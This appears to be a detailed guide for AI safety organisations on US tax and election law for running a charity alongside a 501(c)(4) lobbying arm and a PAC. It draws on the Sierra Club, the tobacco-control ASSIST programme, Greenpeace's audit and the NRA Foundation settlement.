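A group of young lawyers founded the Natural Resources Defense Council in the same year and chose to begin with a charity. That suited their plan to sue polluters and government agencies, but it made them dependent on the IRS, which delayed the Council's charitable status in 1970 while it reviewed whether public-interest law firms qualified. A new charity with an unfamiliar purpose should allow for a similar delay before it promises donors a deduction.

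Which organisation a group forms first has mostly depended on where its money comes from. The NAACP could run on money from its members until it had a charity. A law firm without members could not, and an AI safety group that relies on foundations and a few wealthy donors is in the same position.

Adding an organisation is also easier than changing the status of an existing one. Taxation With Representation asked the IRS in 1974 to recognise it as a charity as well as a 501(c)(4). The IRS refused within months, because the group's charter was too broad and its main activity was lobbying.

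### Section 504 closed the Sierra Club's way out

Since 1976, section 504 of the Internal Revenue Code has barred a charity that loses its status because of lobbying from ever switching to a 501(c)(4), as the Sierra Club did. In December 1987 Congress extended the rule to charities that lose their status for campaign intervention. Churches are exempt from it.

Under the regulations, a charity that loses its charitable status because of lobbying also cannot claim exemption under any other part of section 501(c), though it can apply to become a charity again. Until it succeeds, its donors get no deduction and it is liable for income tax. The Sierra Club's donors lost their deduction, but the club did not become liable for income tax.

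Section 504 applies to an organisation that used to be a charity. A new corporation has never been one, so it can become a 501(c)(4) even if the same people founded it. Congress foresaw that a charity in trouble might hand its assets to such a corporation, and told the Treasury to write rules against it. Those rules are in the Internal Revenue Service's 1990 regulation *Certain transfers made to avoid section 504(a)*.

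Under this regulation the new organisation can lose its own exemption if the charity loses its status for lobbying and a transfer between them meets all of these conditions:

- The same people control both organisations, either when the transfer takes place or at any time in the recipient's next ten tax years.
- The transfer comes less than 24 months before the charity's loss of status takes effect or the IRS proposes it, whichever is earlier, or at any point after that until the charity regains its status.
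- The amount is more than 30% of the charity's net assets or more than 50% of the recipient's, whichever figure is lower.

The 50% figure affects almost every new organisation. Suppose a charity with net assets of $3 million gives $200,000 to a new 501(c)(4) that has $20,000 in the bank. The threshold is the lower of $900,000 and $10,000, so the gift is twenty times the threshold. If the IRS moves against the charity a year later and wins, both organisations could lose their exemptions. This test would not apply if the charity had made the gift three years earlier, or if the new organisation had raised the $200,000 from its own donors.

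The IRS can excuse a large transfer, for example when binding conditions restrict the money to charitable uses, and can penalise a small one if it decides, on all the facts, that the transfer got round section 504. Transfers include the use of property without full payment, so a charity that lends its sister organisation an office or a mailing list may be making one.

These rules would have been very awkward for the Sierra Club. Its *Bulletin* reported net assets of $496,664 at the end of 1965. A lobbying organisation founded after the letter of June 1966 would have started with nothing, so any free transfer from the club would have exceeded the threshold. The new organisation would have had to recruit members, hire staff and perhaps pay to use the club's name, all during the fight over the dams.

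### The constitutional case for a second organisation

Taxation With Representation spent about a decade trying to overturn the lobbying limit. After the IRS refused it charitable status in 1974, it sued for a refund of $378.29 in unemployment tax, which charities did not have to pay, and lost. It also had a sister charity that published a journal and brought lawsuits. A successor took over the work of both and applied to be a single charity that would lobby with deductible gifts. The IRS refused, and the successor sued.

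In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the government. Justice Rehnquist reasoned that tax exemption and deductibility are much like cash grants from the Treasury, so Congress may decline to pay for a group's lobbying without violating its freedom of speech. The group objected that veterans' organisations could use deductible gifts to lobby as much as they liked. Rehnquist replied that Congress was entitled to reward veterans for their service, and that nothing suggested it had meant to suppress particular ideas.

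The Court also told the group that it could solve its problem by going back to having two organisations. In a footnote, it observed that the IRS apparently required only that the two organisations incorporate separately and keep records adequate to show that deductible gifts did not pay for lobbying.

Justice Blackmun, joined by Justices Brennan and Marshall, thought the law was constitutional only because a charity can set up a 501(c)(4) and lobby through it. He pointed out that a charity which lobbies too much loses deductibility for everything it does, including work unrelated to legislation. Taken alone, he argued, that would punish the charity for using a constitutional right. If the IRS tried to limit a charity's control over the 501(c)(4)'s lobbying, he wrote, "the First Amendment problems would be insurmountable".

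Thurgood Marshall, who joined this opinion, had led the Legal Defense Fund through its separation from the NAACP. On Blackmun's reasoning, a general rule against shared directors would be hard to defend. The situations differ somewhat, though, because in 1957 the IRS was worried about a lobbying group controlling a charity, while Blackmun was protecting a charity's control over a lobbying group.

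Blackmun's opinion does not bind later courts, because only three justices signed it. But the majority also relied on the second organisation when it found that the law left the group free to raise deductible gifts for its other work. A later court applied the same reasoning to a church's campaign activity. The church could form a 501(c)(4), which could then form a PAC, according to a case summary by ICNL, a centre that studies nonprofit law. A charity can therefore be fairly confident that it may create a lobbying arm, but it has no comparable protection if it exceeds the limit on its own lobbying.

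### How much lobbying one charity can do

In 1976, Congress created section 504 and, in return, offered charities the 501(h) election in the same act. It offered the election because it was concerned about the substantial-part test, according to a Treasury account in Tax Notes. Congress left that test unchanged for charities that do not elect, and added a note that it was neither approving nor disapproving the *Christian Echoes* ruling, which had rejected a percentage test four years earlier.

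The limit under 501(h) is a share of the charity's "exempt purpose expenditures", roughly what it spends on its charitable work, and the share falls as the charity grows. The rates below are from the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. A charity may spend no more than a quarter of its limit on grassroots lobbying (Political Law Briefing, 2026). The middle column uses the Sierra Club's spending in 1965, the year before the advertisements. The limits are fixed in dollars, but prices have risen roughly tenfold since then, so the last column shows a charity of about the club's 1965 size at today's prices.

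| | Charity spending $2 million | Sierra Club, spending $1,508,353 | Similar charity today, spending $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the first $500,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 15% of the next $500,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| 10% of the next $500,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 5% of the rest | $25,000 | $418 | $675,000 |
| Limit on all lobbying | $250,000 | $225,418 | $900,000 |
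| Limit on grassroots lobbying | $62,500 | $56,354 | $225,000 |
| 1% of spending | $20,000 | $15,084 | $150,000 |

The $2 million charity may spend 12.5% of its budget on lobbying, more than double the 5% in *Seasongood*. If it goes over a limit, it pays a 25% tax on the excess. According to the IRS, it loses its exemption only if its lobbying spending averages more than 150% of a limit over four years. For this charity, that means averaging more than $375,000 a year on all lobbying, or $93,750 on grassroots lobbying.

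The Sierra Club's advertisements would have passed easily. They were grassroots lobbying, and the club put their cost at less than 1% of its 1966 budget. If that budget was close to its 1965 spending, the advertisements cost at most about $15,000, and the club could have spent more than three times as much and still passed.

The result holds even if some of the club's spending is excluded. The 1965 total included about $353,000 for publications and $158,000 for members' outings, and the IRS might have questioned whether all of that was charitable work. Excluding both items, the grassroots limit would still have been about $43,700.

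A full calculation would also include staff time spent on bills, travel to hearings, and any part of the *Bulletin* that counted as lobbying. The accounts do not list these costs separately, but salaries came to $236,911 in 1965. If half of that had been spent on lobbying, the club could still have paid for the advertisements and stayed about $90,000 under the overall limit.

The sum also rightly leaves out volunteers' time, because the 501(h) limits apply only to spending. The IRS does count that time under the substantial-part test.

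On these figures, the club would probably have kept its status in 1966 if the election had existed, but perhaps not for long. A charity that grows mainly by lobbying will eventually reach the limit, and by 1969 the club's staff were testifying before Congress several times a week at their busiest.

### The costs of a second arm, and when one is enough

A second organisation needs its own charter, directors, bank account and books. Staff who work for both organisations have to record their time, and someone has to check that each organisation pays its own bills. Even after the Legal Defense Fund moved out, a courier had to carry misdirected mail between it and the NAACP twice a day. These chores take a larger share of a small group's budget than of a large one's.

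The lost tax deductions may cost more. Suppose the $2 million charity wants to spend $400,000 a year on direct lobbying. It can spend $250,000 itself, and a 501(c)(4) could raise the other $150,000. Donors in the top tax bracket save 35 cents on each dollar they give to a charity, so if they gave all $150,000 to the 501(c)(4) instead, they would lose $52,500 a year in tax savings.

The charity could instead do all the lobbying itself and pay a $37,500 tax on the excess. That is cheaper for one year, and it might suit a charity with a single important bill before Congress. But the charity cannot do this regularly, because average lobbying spending of $400,000 is over the $375,000 at which it loses its exemption, and section 504 then applies. A board might also dislike explaining to donors why it had planned to pay a penalty tax.

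One organisation is therefore enough for many groups. An AI safety charity with a $2 million budget that mostly publishes research and comments on agency rules, and spends perhaps $100,000 a year talking to legislators about bills, is well inside its lobbying limit. It should make the 501(h) election, a one-page form that covers the whole tax year in which the charity files it. The Rose Foundation's *Public Charities can Lobby* (2021) advises that most organisations can lobby more under the election than without it. Churches and private foundations cannot make the election.

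A group can outgrow this arrangement if it wants to buy advertisements that ask the public to write to Congress, because it will reach the grassroots limit long before the overall limit. It can also outgrow it by becoming very large. The overall limit is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches at $17 million of spending. For a charity that spends $50 million, the cap is only 2% of its budget, and it can spend no more than $250,000 of that on grassroots lobbying.

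A charity that expects to reach either limit should create the 501(c)(4) while the IRS has no complaint against it. If the charity will pay to start the new organisation, it should make the gift more than two years before any campaign likely to provoke a challenge. A charity with less time can ask individual donors to fund the 501(c)(4) directly, which avoids the transfer rules, but those donors must be willing to give without a deduction.

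Founders who intend to support candidates need a separate organisation before the first endorsement, because the 501(h) election provides no allowance for campaign intervention.

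## Dividing research, education and lobbying so that a complaint fails

A group with both a charity and a 501(c)(4) has to decide which one does each piece of work and which one pays for it. It also has to keep records so that it can explain those decisions years later to an investigator who starts from an opponent's complaint.

Anti-smoking groups have more experience with such complaints than most. *Intimidation against advocates and researchers in the tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food spaces*, a 2024 review, found nine sources that described industry complaints to authorities about advocates and researchers, and eight of them concerned tobacco.

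### How the anti-smoking groups divide their work

The American Cancer Society, founded in 1913, is a charity that pays for cancer research, patient services and public education. Its advocacy arm, the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network, is a 501(c)(4) that dates from 2001. According to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the Network took in $49.8 million and spent $53.1 million. It spent about $31.1 million on access to health care, $14.7 million on prevention and screening (which includes tobacco policy) and $3.5 million on support for cancer research.

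Much of the Network's money comes from the charity. Grantable's *American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network Inc*, a tally of IRS filings, lists three grants from the Society between 2020 and 2024, totaling $98 million. A charity can legally give money to a 501(c)(4), but it needs to restrict how the recipient uses it. If a charity has made the 501(h) election and gives an unrestricted grant to a group that lobbies, Treasury rules count the grant as the charity's own lobbying, up to the amount the recipient spends on lobbying, and count it first as grassroots lobbying.

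The $2 million charity from the previous section may spend $62,500 a year on grassroots lobbying. If it gives $100,000 with no conditions to a 501(c)(4) that spends $300,000 on advertisements asking people to write to Congress, the whole $100,000 counts as the charity's grassroots lobbying. The charity then owes a 25% tax on the $37,500 excess, or $9,375. None of the grant would count if the grant agreement had limited the money to a public education project and the 501(c)(4)'s accounts showed that it complied.

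The Society's grants raise the same issue on a larger scale. If it has made the election, it can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, so nearly all of the $98 million had to pay for other work.

Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights campaigns for smoke-free laws, while its sister charity, the American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation, does research and education. *Mobilizing to overcome tobacco industry interference in lawmaking* (Kennedy, Gray and Ballweg, 2021) traces their work back more than 40 years. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a charity dating from the mid-1990s, also has a 501(c)(4), the Tobacco-Free Kids Action Fund.

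Arms like these can do different work on the same subject. On smoking in restaurants, for example, the charity can collect and publish evidence on second-hand smoke, while the 501(c)(4) asks a city council to pass an ordinance.

### The complaints against ASSIST

Through the American Stop Smoking Intervention Study (ASSIST), the National Cancer Institute, a federal agency, funded 17 state health departments from 1991 to 1999 to reduce smoking, mainly by changing policy. The American Cancer Society was its partner, according to the institute's *American Stop Smoking Intervention Study (ASSIST) Evaluation*.

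Tobacco companies considered ASSIST a serious threat because it paid for local coalitions that could campaign in many towns at once. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, expected at least 90 fights over local ordinances in Minnesota alone in 1995.

The evidence for this comes from the industry's own files, which lawsuits made public in the late 1990s. White, Bero and colleagues reviewed about 1,350 of these documents for *Tobacco Industry Challenge to ASSIST* and analysed the 166 on strategy against the programme.

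A Tobacco Institute memo of December 1994 compared the bodies that might hear a complaint. Under federal contract rules, the complainant would probably have to be a losing bidder, and the contractor would likely have to repay only what it had spent on lobbying. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services would take a complaint from anyone and had more remedies available. The memo therefore suggested a campaign to send the inspector general dozens of complaints. A public relations consultant in Washington State later told the Institute that the objective was a "chilling effect" on anti-smoking activists.

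White and colleagues report these complaints and results:

| Where | Who complained | To which body | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | American Constitutional Law Foundation, which the Tobacco Institute paid $60,000 in 1995 | Secretary of state | Three minor violations by the health department |
| Colorado | The same foundation | Federal court | Dismissed for lack of evidence, and again on appeal |
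| Minnesota | Minnesota Grocers Association, an ally of the industry | State Ethical Practices Board | 15 of 16 complaints dismissed; one coalition had not disclosed $40 |
| Washington State | The owner of some Seattle tobacco shops, whose legal fees the Tobacco Institute paid | Public Disclosure Commission | Four programmes not disclosed; $2,500 penalty |
| Maine | A lawyer with tobacco clients | State attorney general | No evidence of any breach of state law |
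| Federal | A House appropriations subcommittee | Inspector general | One advertisement, costing $1,470, that federal money should not have paid for |

Auditors from the National Cancer Institute later decided that even the $1,470 advertisement, which supported a ban on smoking in New Jersey casinos, was a proper expense. The same tactic worked better against the industry. After anti-smoking advocates complained to New York's lobbying commission in 1998, the Tobacco Institute admitted failing to report $443,072 of lobbying.

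Even the complaints that failed took a lot of work to answer. Washington State's health department spent 360 staff hours supplying more than 5,000 pages of records to the tobacco industry's lawyers, and Massachusetts hired a half-time lawyer to handle requests for documents. The industry's consultant in Minnesota reported that the health department there had put the whole ASSIST project on hold until the investigations finished.

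The Colorado complaints came out of a campaign to raise the state's cigarette tax by 50 cents a pack. A poll in spring 1993 found 72% of voters in favour, but in November 1994 60% voted against the increase. The industry had spent more than $5 million opposing it, so nobody can say how much the accusations contributed to the defeat.

### Limits on grants and limits on charities

The complaints against ASSIST were mostly about how its contractors spent government money, which is a separate question from how much a charity may lobby. The American Cancer Society could lobby Congress with its own money, within the tax limits, but it could not use any federal contract money to do so, even if it was still under those limits.

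The grant rules were sometimes looser than the tax rules. Under instructions the National Cancer Institute issued in 1997, a charity could still use its ASSIST money to lobby a city council. For tax purposes, however, the charity had to count that lobbying towards its limit.

The grant rules also changed while the programme was running, partly because of the industry. The Tobacco Institute wrote in a 1994 memo that "we were able to attach an amendment" to a law on federal contracts. The amendment banned, for the first time, using contract money to lobby local legislatures. The ban took effect on 1 October 1995, and the Minnesota grocers complained 17 days later. But it covered only new contracts, and Minnesota had signed its contract in 1991.

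Private money avoids the grant rules but is still subject to the tax rules. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a private foundation, ran SmokeLess States, the only programme to fund state coalitions led from outside health departments, according to the National Academies' *Ending the Tobacco Problem* (2007). In July 1994 a Washington law firm warned the foundation that it could face "adverse tax consequences" from a public education campaign in Colorado timed for the months before the tax vote. Opponents of an AI safety charity could send a similar letter to its largest funder, who may be easier to frighten than the charity.

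An AI safety charity that takes a federal research grant has to satisfy both sets of rules. It should keep the grant in a separate account and pay for any lobbying from other money.

### How far health workers held back

The tobacco industry's complaints did more harm by making people cautious than by exposing wrongdoing. *Tobacco industry allegations of "illegal lobbying" and state tobacco control* (Bialous, Fox and Glantz, 2001) reports interviews with ASSIST project managers in all 17 states. The industry had filed formal complaints in only four states, but managers in 11 reported some self-censorship in their policy work, so at least seven states held back without a formal complaint.

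This finding depends on managers' accounts of their own programmes, and some may have blamed the industry for caution that had other causes. But they had little to gain by admitting they had avoided lawful work. White and Bero (2004), in *Public Health under Attack*, also conclude from the industry's documents that the campaign had a chilling effect, although executives were sometimes frustrated with the results.

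Bialous and colleagues found that the complaints had a temporary effect in the four states that received them. Minnesota's coalition later won one of the country's strongest laws against selling tobacco to minors.

Some of the caution came from misunderstanding the law. According to White and colleagues, some staff and coalition members interpreted the limits on lobbying too broadly and believed that they could not do advocacy at all. (People who had worked on ASSIST wrote most of the official history. As the National Cancer Institute's preface acknowledges, only the analysis of industry documents is independent of them.)

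The National Cancer Institute responded in 1997 by telling staff what they could do as well as what they could not. They could lobby regulatory agencies, promote voluntary smoking bans in workplaces, call for the enforcement of existing laws and run public education campaigns. An AI safety group should give its staff a similar list. Staff who hear only about the prohibitions may give up lawful and useful work, such as commenting on an agency's testing rules.

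Advance warning also helped. When a request for all of ASSIST's documents reached Maine in November 1996, the staff recognised the pattern from other states. They invited local television stations to film them searching through boxes and filing cabinets.

### The complaint against Greenpeace

Greenpeace USA also has a charity and a 501(c)(4). In September 2003, Public Interest Watch asked the IRS to audit it for money laundering and "blatant self-dealing" (Butler 2006, *Greenpeace targeted by Exxon-backed group*). The central accusation was that the charity was passing deductible gifts to the advocacy arm.

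The American Cancer Society openly makes such grants, which are lawful if the charity properly restricts how the money can be used. The accusation against Greenpeace therefore depended on what its accounts showed about how the advocacy arm had spent the money.

The IRS opened its investigation in September 2005, two years after the complaint. It checked whether Greenpeace had done anything that either of its tax statuses prohibited, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Remember When the IRS Targeted Environmental Organizations?*. In March 2006 the IRS decided that Greenpeace could remain tax-exempt.

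John Passacantando, who ran Greenpeace USA, described the audit in Democracy Now!'s *IRS Audited Greenpeace At Request of ExxonMobil-Funded Group*. The IRS spent three months in Greenpeace's offices, and he said the auditor praised the organization's openness and bookkeeping.

However, Rosenblum (2006), writing for PR Watch, reports that the IRS's letter listed nine deficiencies in Greenpeace's activities, including unspecified illegal acts. The group kept its exemption because these acts were not its primary purpose. They may have been protests, since Passacantando recalled that the auditor saw a photograph of activists occupying an Exxon station and said the illegal activity had to stop. A group with good accounts can answer a complaint about money, but an auditor who comes to check the accounts may also look at everything else the group does.

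The complainant's finances became public that same month. Public Interest Watch had received $124,094 in the year to July 2004, and $120,000 of it (97%) came from the oil company ExxonMobil, a frequent target of Greenpeace protests. An ExxonMobil spokesman said the company had played no role in requesting the audit, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Exxon Financed Watchdog Group That Sought Greenpeace Audit* (2006).

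Dezenhall Resources, a public relations firm, may also have been involved. Business Week's *The Pit Bull Of Public Relations* (2006) quotes an unnamed person as saying that the firm helped create Public Interest Watch specifically to get the IRS to pursue Greenpeace. Two of Public Interest Watch's three founding board members had worked for the firm. The third, Michael Hardiman, said he had started the group after disputes with nonprofits over land use.

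The money and the timing make it reasonable to suspect that ExxonMobil asked for the complaint, but they don't prove it. The evidence that the complaint led to the audit is stronger, because the auditor told Passacantando so, according to Burton's account of the Wall Street Journal's investigation. Public Interest Watch had also asked for an audit of the Dogwood Alliance, a smaller environmental group. The IRS audited Dogwood in 2004 and left its exemption in place, but the auditor said he did not know what had prompted the audit.

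Anyone can complain to the IRS, including advocacy groups. In October 2006 the consumer group Public Citizen (2006) accused the US Chamber of Commerce of failing to disclose political spending, and applied for the tax code's reward for informants. An AI safety group should expect a complaint if its work begins to affect a large industry.

### A procedure for classifying work

These cases suggest a procedure that a small group could follow without a full-time lawyer.

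The group should classify each activity before it starts. Whoever proposes a project should write down whether it will mention a candidate, whether it will refer to a specific bill or proposal and take a view on it, who will receive it, and whether it will ask them to do anything. The answers determine which arm does the work and which budget pays for it. Small items and payments to other groups should be classified too, since the three violations in Colorado were a mention of the tax vote in a newsletter, a conference presentation that nobody gave, and membership dues to a coalition that supported the campaign.

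Staff should log their time as they work, including the hours they spend preparing. Suppose a researcher costs the charity $150,000 a year for 1,800 hours, or about $83 an hour. If she spends 90 hours on direct lobbying, the charity counts $7,500 towards its limit, plus a share of its overheads. The 501(c)(4) pays for any hours she works for it. Without a log, the charity would have to reconstruct the figure from calendars and emails, and an auditor would have little reason to trust the result.

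The charity should keep its research open to all sides. The regulation's exemption for nonpartisan analysis lets a report reach a conclusion about a bill if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion, and if the charity doesn't send it only to people on one side. An AI safety charity could meet these conditions by answering AI companies' best objections in the report, publishing it online, and sending it to the bill's opponents as well as its supporters.

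Finally, staff should write down the reasons for each classification in a dated note and file it. Washington State's case took about four years to reach a final order, and in that time the people who made a decision may leave. A paragraph written before the project begins is better evidence than a long memo written after an investigator calls. Staff should assume that an opponent may read the note, since the tobacco industry built its complaints out of ASSIST's own documents.

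Each arm should also keep its own files. The Coalition for a Tobacco-Free Colorado, a charity, stored its records in the state health department's offices. It removed them the day after the industry's lawyers asked to see them, but the lawyers sued and won because the files had been accessible to state employees. The lawyers obtained the coalition's application to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which set out its plans for the months before the vote. An AI safety charity that shares an office or a drive with a laboratory at a public university could have to disclose its records for the same reason.

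### Hard cases

Suppose a charity spends $80,000 on a technical report about testing AI models, and the last page recommends that Congress pass a particular bill. Sending the report to a senator would ordinarily be direct lobbying. It probably qualifies as nonpartisan analysis instead if the rest of the report presents the evidence fairly, including the case against the bill, and anyone can read it. It would not qualify if the last page also told readers to call their senators.

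If the charity mails out copies of the report three months later with a request to write to Congress, the rules can then treat the cost of the report as grassroots lobbying, unless the charity prepared it mainly for some other purpose. Only costs from the six months before the mailing count. If the whole $80,000 counted, the $2 million charity would be $17,500 over its grassroots limit and would owe $4,375 in tax. The charity can best protect itself by publishing the report widely before anyone campaigns with it and by having a dated note of why it commissioned the work.

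The charity could also leave the recommendation out and let the 501(c)(4) endorse the bill in a short paper of its own. This is the easiest arrangement to defend. However, legislators may give more weight to a recommendation from the researchers than to one from a lobbying group, and a charity that never states its conclusions gives up something the law allows.

Model legislation is easier to misclassify. White and colleagues describe support for a policy as advocacy until a legislature is considering a bill, and as lobbying after that. Tax law draws the line earlier, because "specific legislation" includes a specific proposal that the charity supports, even if nobody has introduced it. A researcher who drafts a bill on AI testing and takes it to a senator's aide is therefore lobbying, and the hours spent drafting count too.

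A meeting can turn into lobbying halfway through. Suppose a Senate aide invites the researcher who costs $83 an hour to explain how AI testing works, and after 40 minutes he asks her which of two amendments is better. Her explanation wasn't lobbying, but answering this question would be, because no committee has requested her advice in writing. She can still answer him. If that takes 20 minutes, she logs about $28 against the charity's $250,000 limit.

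## Adding an electoral arm and keeping its money separate

A group that keeps losing votes in Congress may decide to help elect different members. Charities cannot legally take part in election campaigns, so the group has to use another body for this work and keep charitable money out of it. The National Rifle Association (NRA) and the gun-control groups that oppose it have all added electoral arms, and the NRA's recent troubles show several ways the separation can fail.

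### How the NRA acquired its arms

The NRA was founded in 1871 to improve marksmanship, and it still trains shooters and runs competitions. It is a 501(c)(4) with a large paying membership. It formed a lobbying arm, the Institute for Legislative Action, in 1975 and a PAC, the Political Victory Fund, in July 1976.

The Institute is a division of the NRA because a 501(c)(4) can lobby with its own money. The Fund needed separate money because election law bars a corporation from giving its general funds to federal candidates. The Fund contributes to candidates and grades them on gun rights. The grades cost little to produce, but they matter only because many NRA members vote by them. A group with few members would get much less out of a scorecard.

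The NRA already had both arms when its members turned it towards gun rights at the 1977 convention in Cincinnati. They removed a leadership that favoured hunting, conservation and marksmanship.

The NRA set up its charity, the NRA Foundation, last. According to the NRA's *Complaint* (2026) in its lawsuit against the Foundation, it did so in 1990 so that donors could make deductible gifts for its educational, scientific and charitable work. The Friends of NRA programme holds hundreds of fundraising events a year and, by the NRA's account, has raised about $1.2 billion for the Foundation since about 1993.

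There is no sign that an IRS challenge led the NRA to create any of these arms. The NRA says it created the Foundation to offer donors a tax deduction, and it created the PAC because of election law. The Institute was probably more a response to the fight over gun laws, which Congress had tightened in 1968.

### The gun-control groups

The main gun-control groups have ended up with much the same set of organisations as the NRA.

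| Family | Charity | 501(c)(4) | Electoral committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRA | NRA Foundation, now the 1791 Foundation | NRA, including its lobbying institute | Political Victory Fund |
| Brady | Brady Center to Prevent Gun Violence | Brady Campaign to Prevent Gun Violence | Brady PAC |
| Giffords | Giffords Law Center | Giffords | Giffords PAC |
| Everytown | Everytown for Gun Safety Support Fund | Everytown for Gun Safety Action Fund | Everytown for Gun Safety Victory Fund |

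These groups came to have both a charity and a 501(c)(4) in different ways. Brady began as a lobbying group in 1974 and added a charity in 1983. Gabrielle Giffords, a former congresswoman who survived a shooting, started a 501(c)(4) and a super PAC in 2013, and gained a charity three years later by joining with an existing group of lawyers. Everytown launched in 2014, when Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, pledged $50 million to the cause. March For Our Lives, which students founded after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, also has a charity and a 501(c)(4).

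None of these groups is known to have adopted its structure because of an IRS challenge. Most of them formed decades after the Sierra Club lost its deductibility, when lawyers could already offer a standard structure.

The NRA and Everytown also get their money from different places. Dues are a main source of income for the NRA, which took in about $176 million in 2024 and spent about $209 million. Everytown has relied much more on Bloomberg and other large donors. Before the 2020 elections, it announced plans to spend $60 million on them. Such large donors can do without the tax deduction, so Everytown could put a lot of money into elections from early on.

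### Which body should do the election work?

A 501(c)(4) can endorse candidates and pay for advertisements about them without setting up a new organization or fund, as long as it acts independently of the candidates and reports the spending to the FEC.

An AI safety group needs a PAC only if it wants to give money to candidates. Its 501(c)(4) can pay the PAC's rent and staff, but each donor can give the PAC at most $5,000 a year, so raising $1.2 million in a year would take at least 240 donors. The PAC would generally have to find them among the organisation's members and certain staff.

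A super PAC could raise the same sum from one person. It suits a group with a few rich supporters and no mass membership, a description that fits most AI safety groups better than the NRA. A 501(c)(4) may give to a super PAC, but the gift counts toward the limit on the 501(c)(4)'s own campaign spending.

Electoral spending also exposes a group to legal challenges from its opponents. Giffords complained to the FEC about allegedly unlawful campaign spending by the NRA, and when the agency failed to act, Giffords sued it in 2019 and won. That allowed Giffords to sue NRA affiliates directly. The NRA later tried to overturn the judgment, but in September 2026 an appeals court ruled that it could not appeal because it had not been a party to the case, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission Opinion* (2026). A group that enters elections should expect its rivals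 to read its FEC reports closely and to go to court if the agency does nothing.

A small group may reasonably decide to stay out of elections. Endorsing one candidate can turn the other against the group, and an AI safety bill may need votes from both parties.

### The Foundation's loans to the NRA

The Foundation could lawfully support the NRA's charitable programmes but not its campaigns. In August 2020 the attorney general of the District of Columbia, where the Foundation is incorporated, sued both organisations. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *AG Racine Sues NRA Foundation for Diverting Charitable Funds* sets out the allegations.

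In 2017 the Foundation's board approved a $5 million loan to the NRA, although it knew the NRA was in financial trouble. It approved another $5 million in 2018, then repeatedly agreed to easier terms, including one that let the NRA repay other debt first. The NRA still owed $5 million when the District sued.

The Foundation also had no staff of its own and paid the NRA to run it. In 2018 the NRA raised its fees by nearly $5.9 million, including a $4 million "catch up fee" due immediately. The Foundation's board agreed after a meeting of less than 50 minutes. It had no documents showing that the fees paid for charitable work rather than the NRA's other activities.

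The attorney general blamed the NRA's control over the Foundation. The NRA chose the trustees, many of whom also sat on the NRA's board, and they typically voted for whatever it asked.

The two organisations denied the claims and settled in April 2024 without admitting liability. The NRA's lobbying institute called the result a victory, with no fines or penalties, in *NRA Scores Legal Victory in Dispute with DC Attorney General* (NRA-ILA, 2024). Insurance Journal's *District of Columbia AG Settles With NRA Over Alleged Violations* (2024) explains that the District's nonprofit law does not authorise penalties, so the lack of a fine is not evidence of a weak case. The attorney general said the NRA had repaid the loans only after the suit, while the NRA said it had agreed to repay them before then.

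Everytown (2024) called the settlement "yet another embarrassment for the NRA" on the day it was announced.

The District sued under its law on nonprofit corporations and did not need to prove that any charitable money had reached a candidate. Trustees can breach their duty to a charity by making a bad loan to a sister organisation, even if the borrower spends the money on office rent. A group that thinks only about the IRS may overlook the attorney general, who is the official most likely to sue it.

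### The controls in the settlement

The D.C. Superior Court's *Consent Judgment* (2024) required the Foundation to adopt a set of written policies. A much smaller group could copy most of them:

- Before receiving a grant, the NRA must list the programmes it wants funded and give a budget for each. Both organisations then make a written agreement.
- The NRA may spend the money only on those programmes, and may not use it for anything a charity could not do. It must document its expenses, report on the results and return whatever it does not spend as agreed.
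- The Foundation reviews the spending at least once a year, and can refuse any request.
- A shared-services agreement lists what the organisations share, such as staff, offices and computers, and gives the method for dividing each cost. If the Foundation rents space from the NRA, it needs a written lease.
- For a loan of $250,000 or more, trustees with a conflict of interest may not vote, and the others must record their reasons. On repayment, the NRA must certify that it did not use the money for lobbying or campaigns.

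The judgment did not prohibit people from serving on both boards, but it required annual training and disclosure of conflicts, and an audit committee whose members had no relationship that would interfere with their judgment. The judgment's terms expire at the end of 2026, or in April 2027 if the Foundation missed a deadline for adopting the policies.

If a group has a PAC, its 501(c)(4) should also keep the charity's grant in a separate account, not in the general account that pays for election advertisements or the PAC's running costs. The PAC needs its own account for contributions. The charity cannot give the PAC free use of its office, staff or mailing list, because that would support candidates just as a donation would.

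Kindell and Reilly explain in *Lobbying Issues* that under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a 501(c)(4) that lobbies cannot receive federal grants or loans. An AI safety group that wants a federal research grant should therefore apply through its charity.

### An example with a $600,000 grant

Suppose an AI safety charity has $5 million of exempt purpose expenditures a year. Its sister 501(c)(4) spends $3 million: $1.2 million on elections, $1.2 million on lobbying and $600,000 on a public education project about testing AI models. The charity pays for the project with a grant.

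The grant is safe if the agreement limits it to the project, bars lobbying and campaign work, and requires separate accounting, and if the 501(c)(4) follows it. None of the $600,000 then counts as lobbying by the charity.

Without those conditions, according to Alliance for Justice's *What to Know About Advocacy Grants*, the IRS would presume that the grant was for lobbying and would count it first as grassroots lobbying. If the 501(c)(4) spent $500,000 on grassroots lobbying, then $500,000 of the grant would count as grassroots lobbying and the other $100,000 as direct lobbying.

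The charity's limits are $100,000 for grassroots lobbying and $400,000 for all lobbying. It would exceed the grassroots limit by $400,000 and owe $100,000 in tax, even if it did no other lobbying that year. A worse risk is that some of the money might have paid for election work, and the charity could lose its tax exemption as a result.

The charity could also fund some lobbying. Alliance for Justice (2021) provides a sample board resolution that sets such a grant at 95% of the charity's lobbying limit, minus what the charity has already spent on lobbying. If this charity had spent $150,000, it could grant $230,000 for lobbying and restrict the other $370,000 to education. That is lawful but leaves only $20,000 of the limit for mistakes. The grant would also need a separate cap on grassroots lobbying and a ban on election work.

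Even a properly restricted grant can indirectly help the 501(c)(4) in elections, because it frees up money the group would otherwise have spent on education. Alliance for Justice's *How to Fund a 501c4* (2021) presents this as an advantage of private foundation grants. Such a grant is reasonably safe when the charity would have wanted the project anyway.

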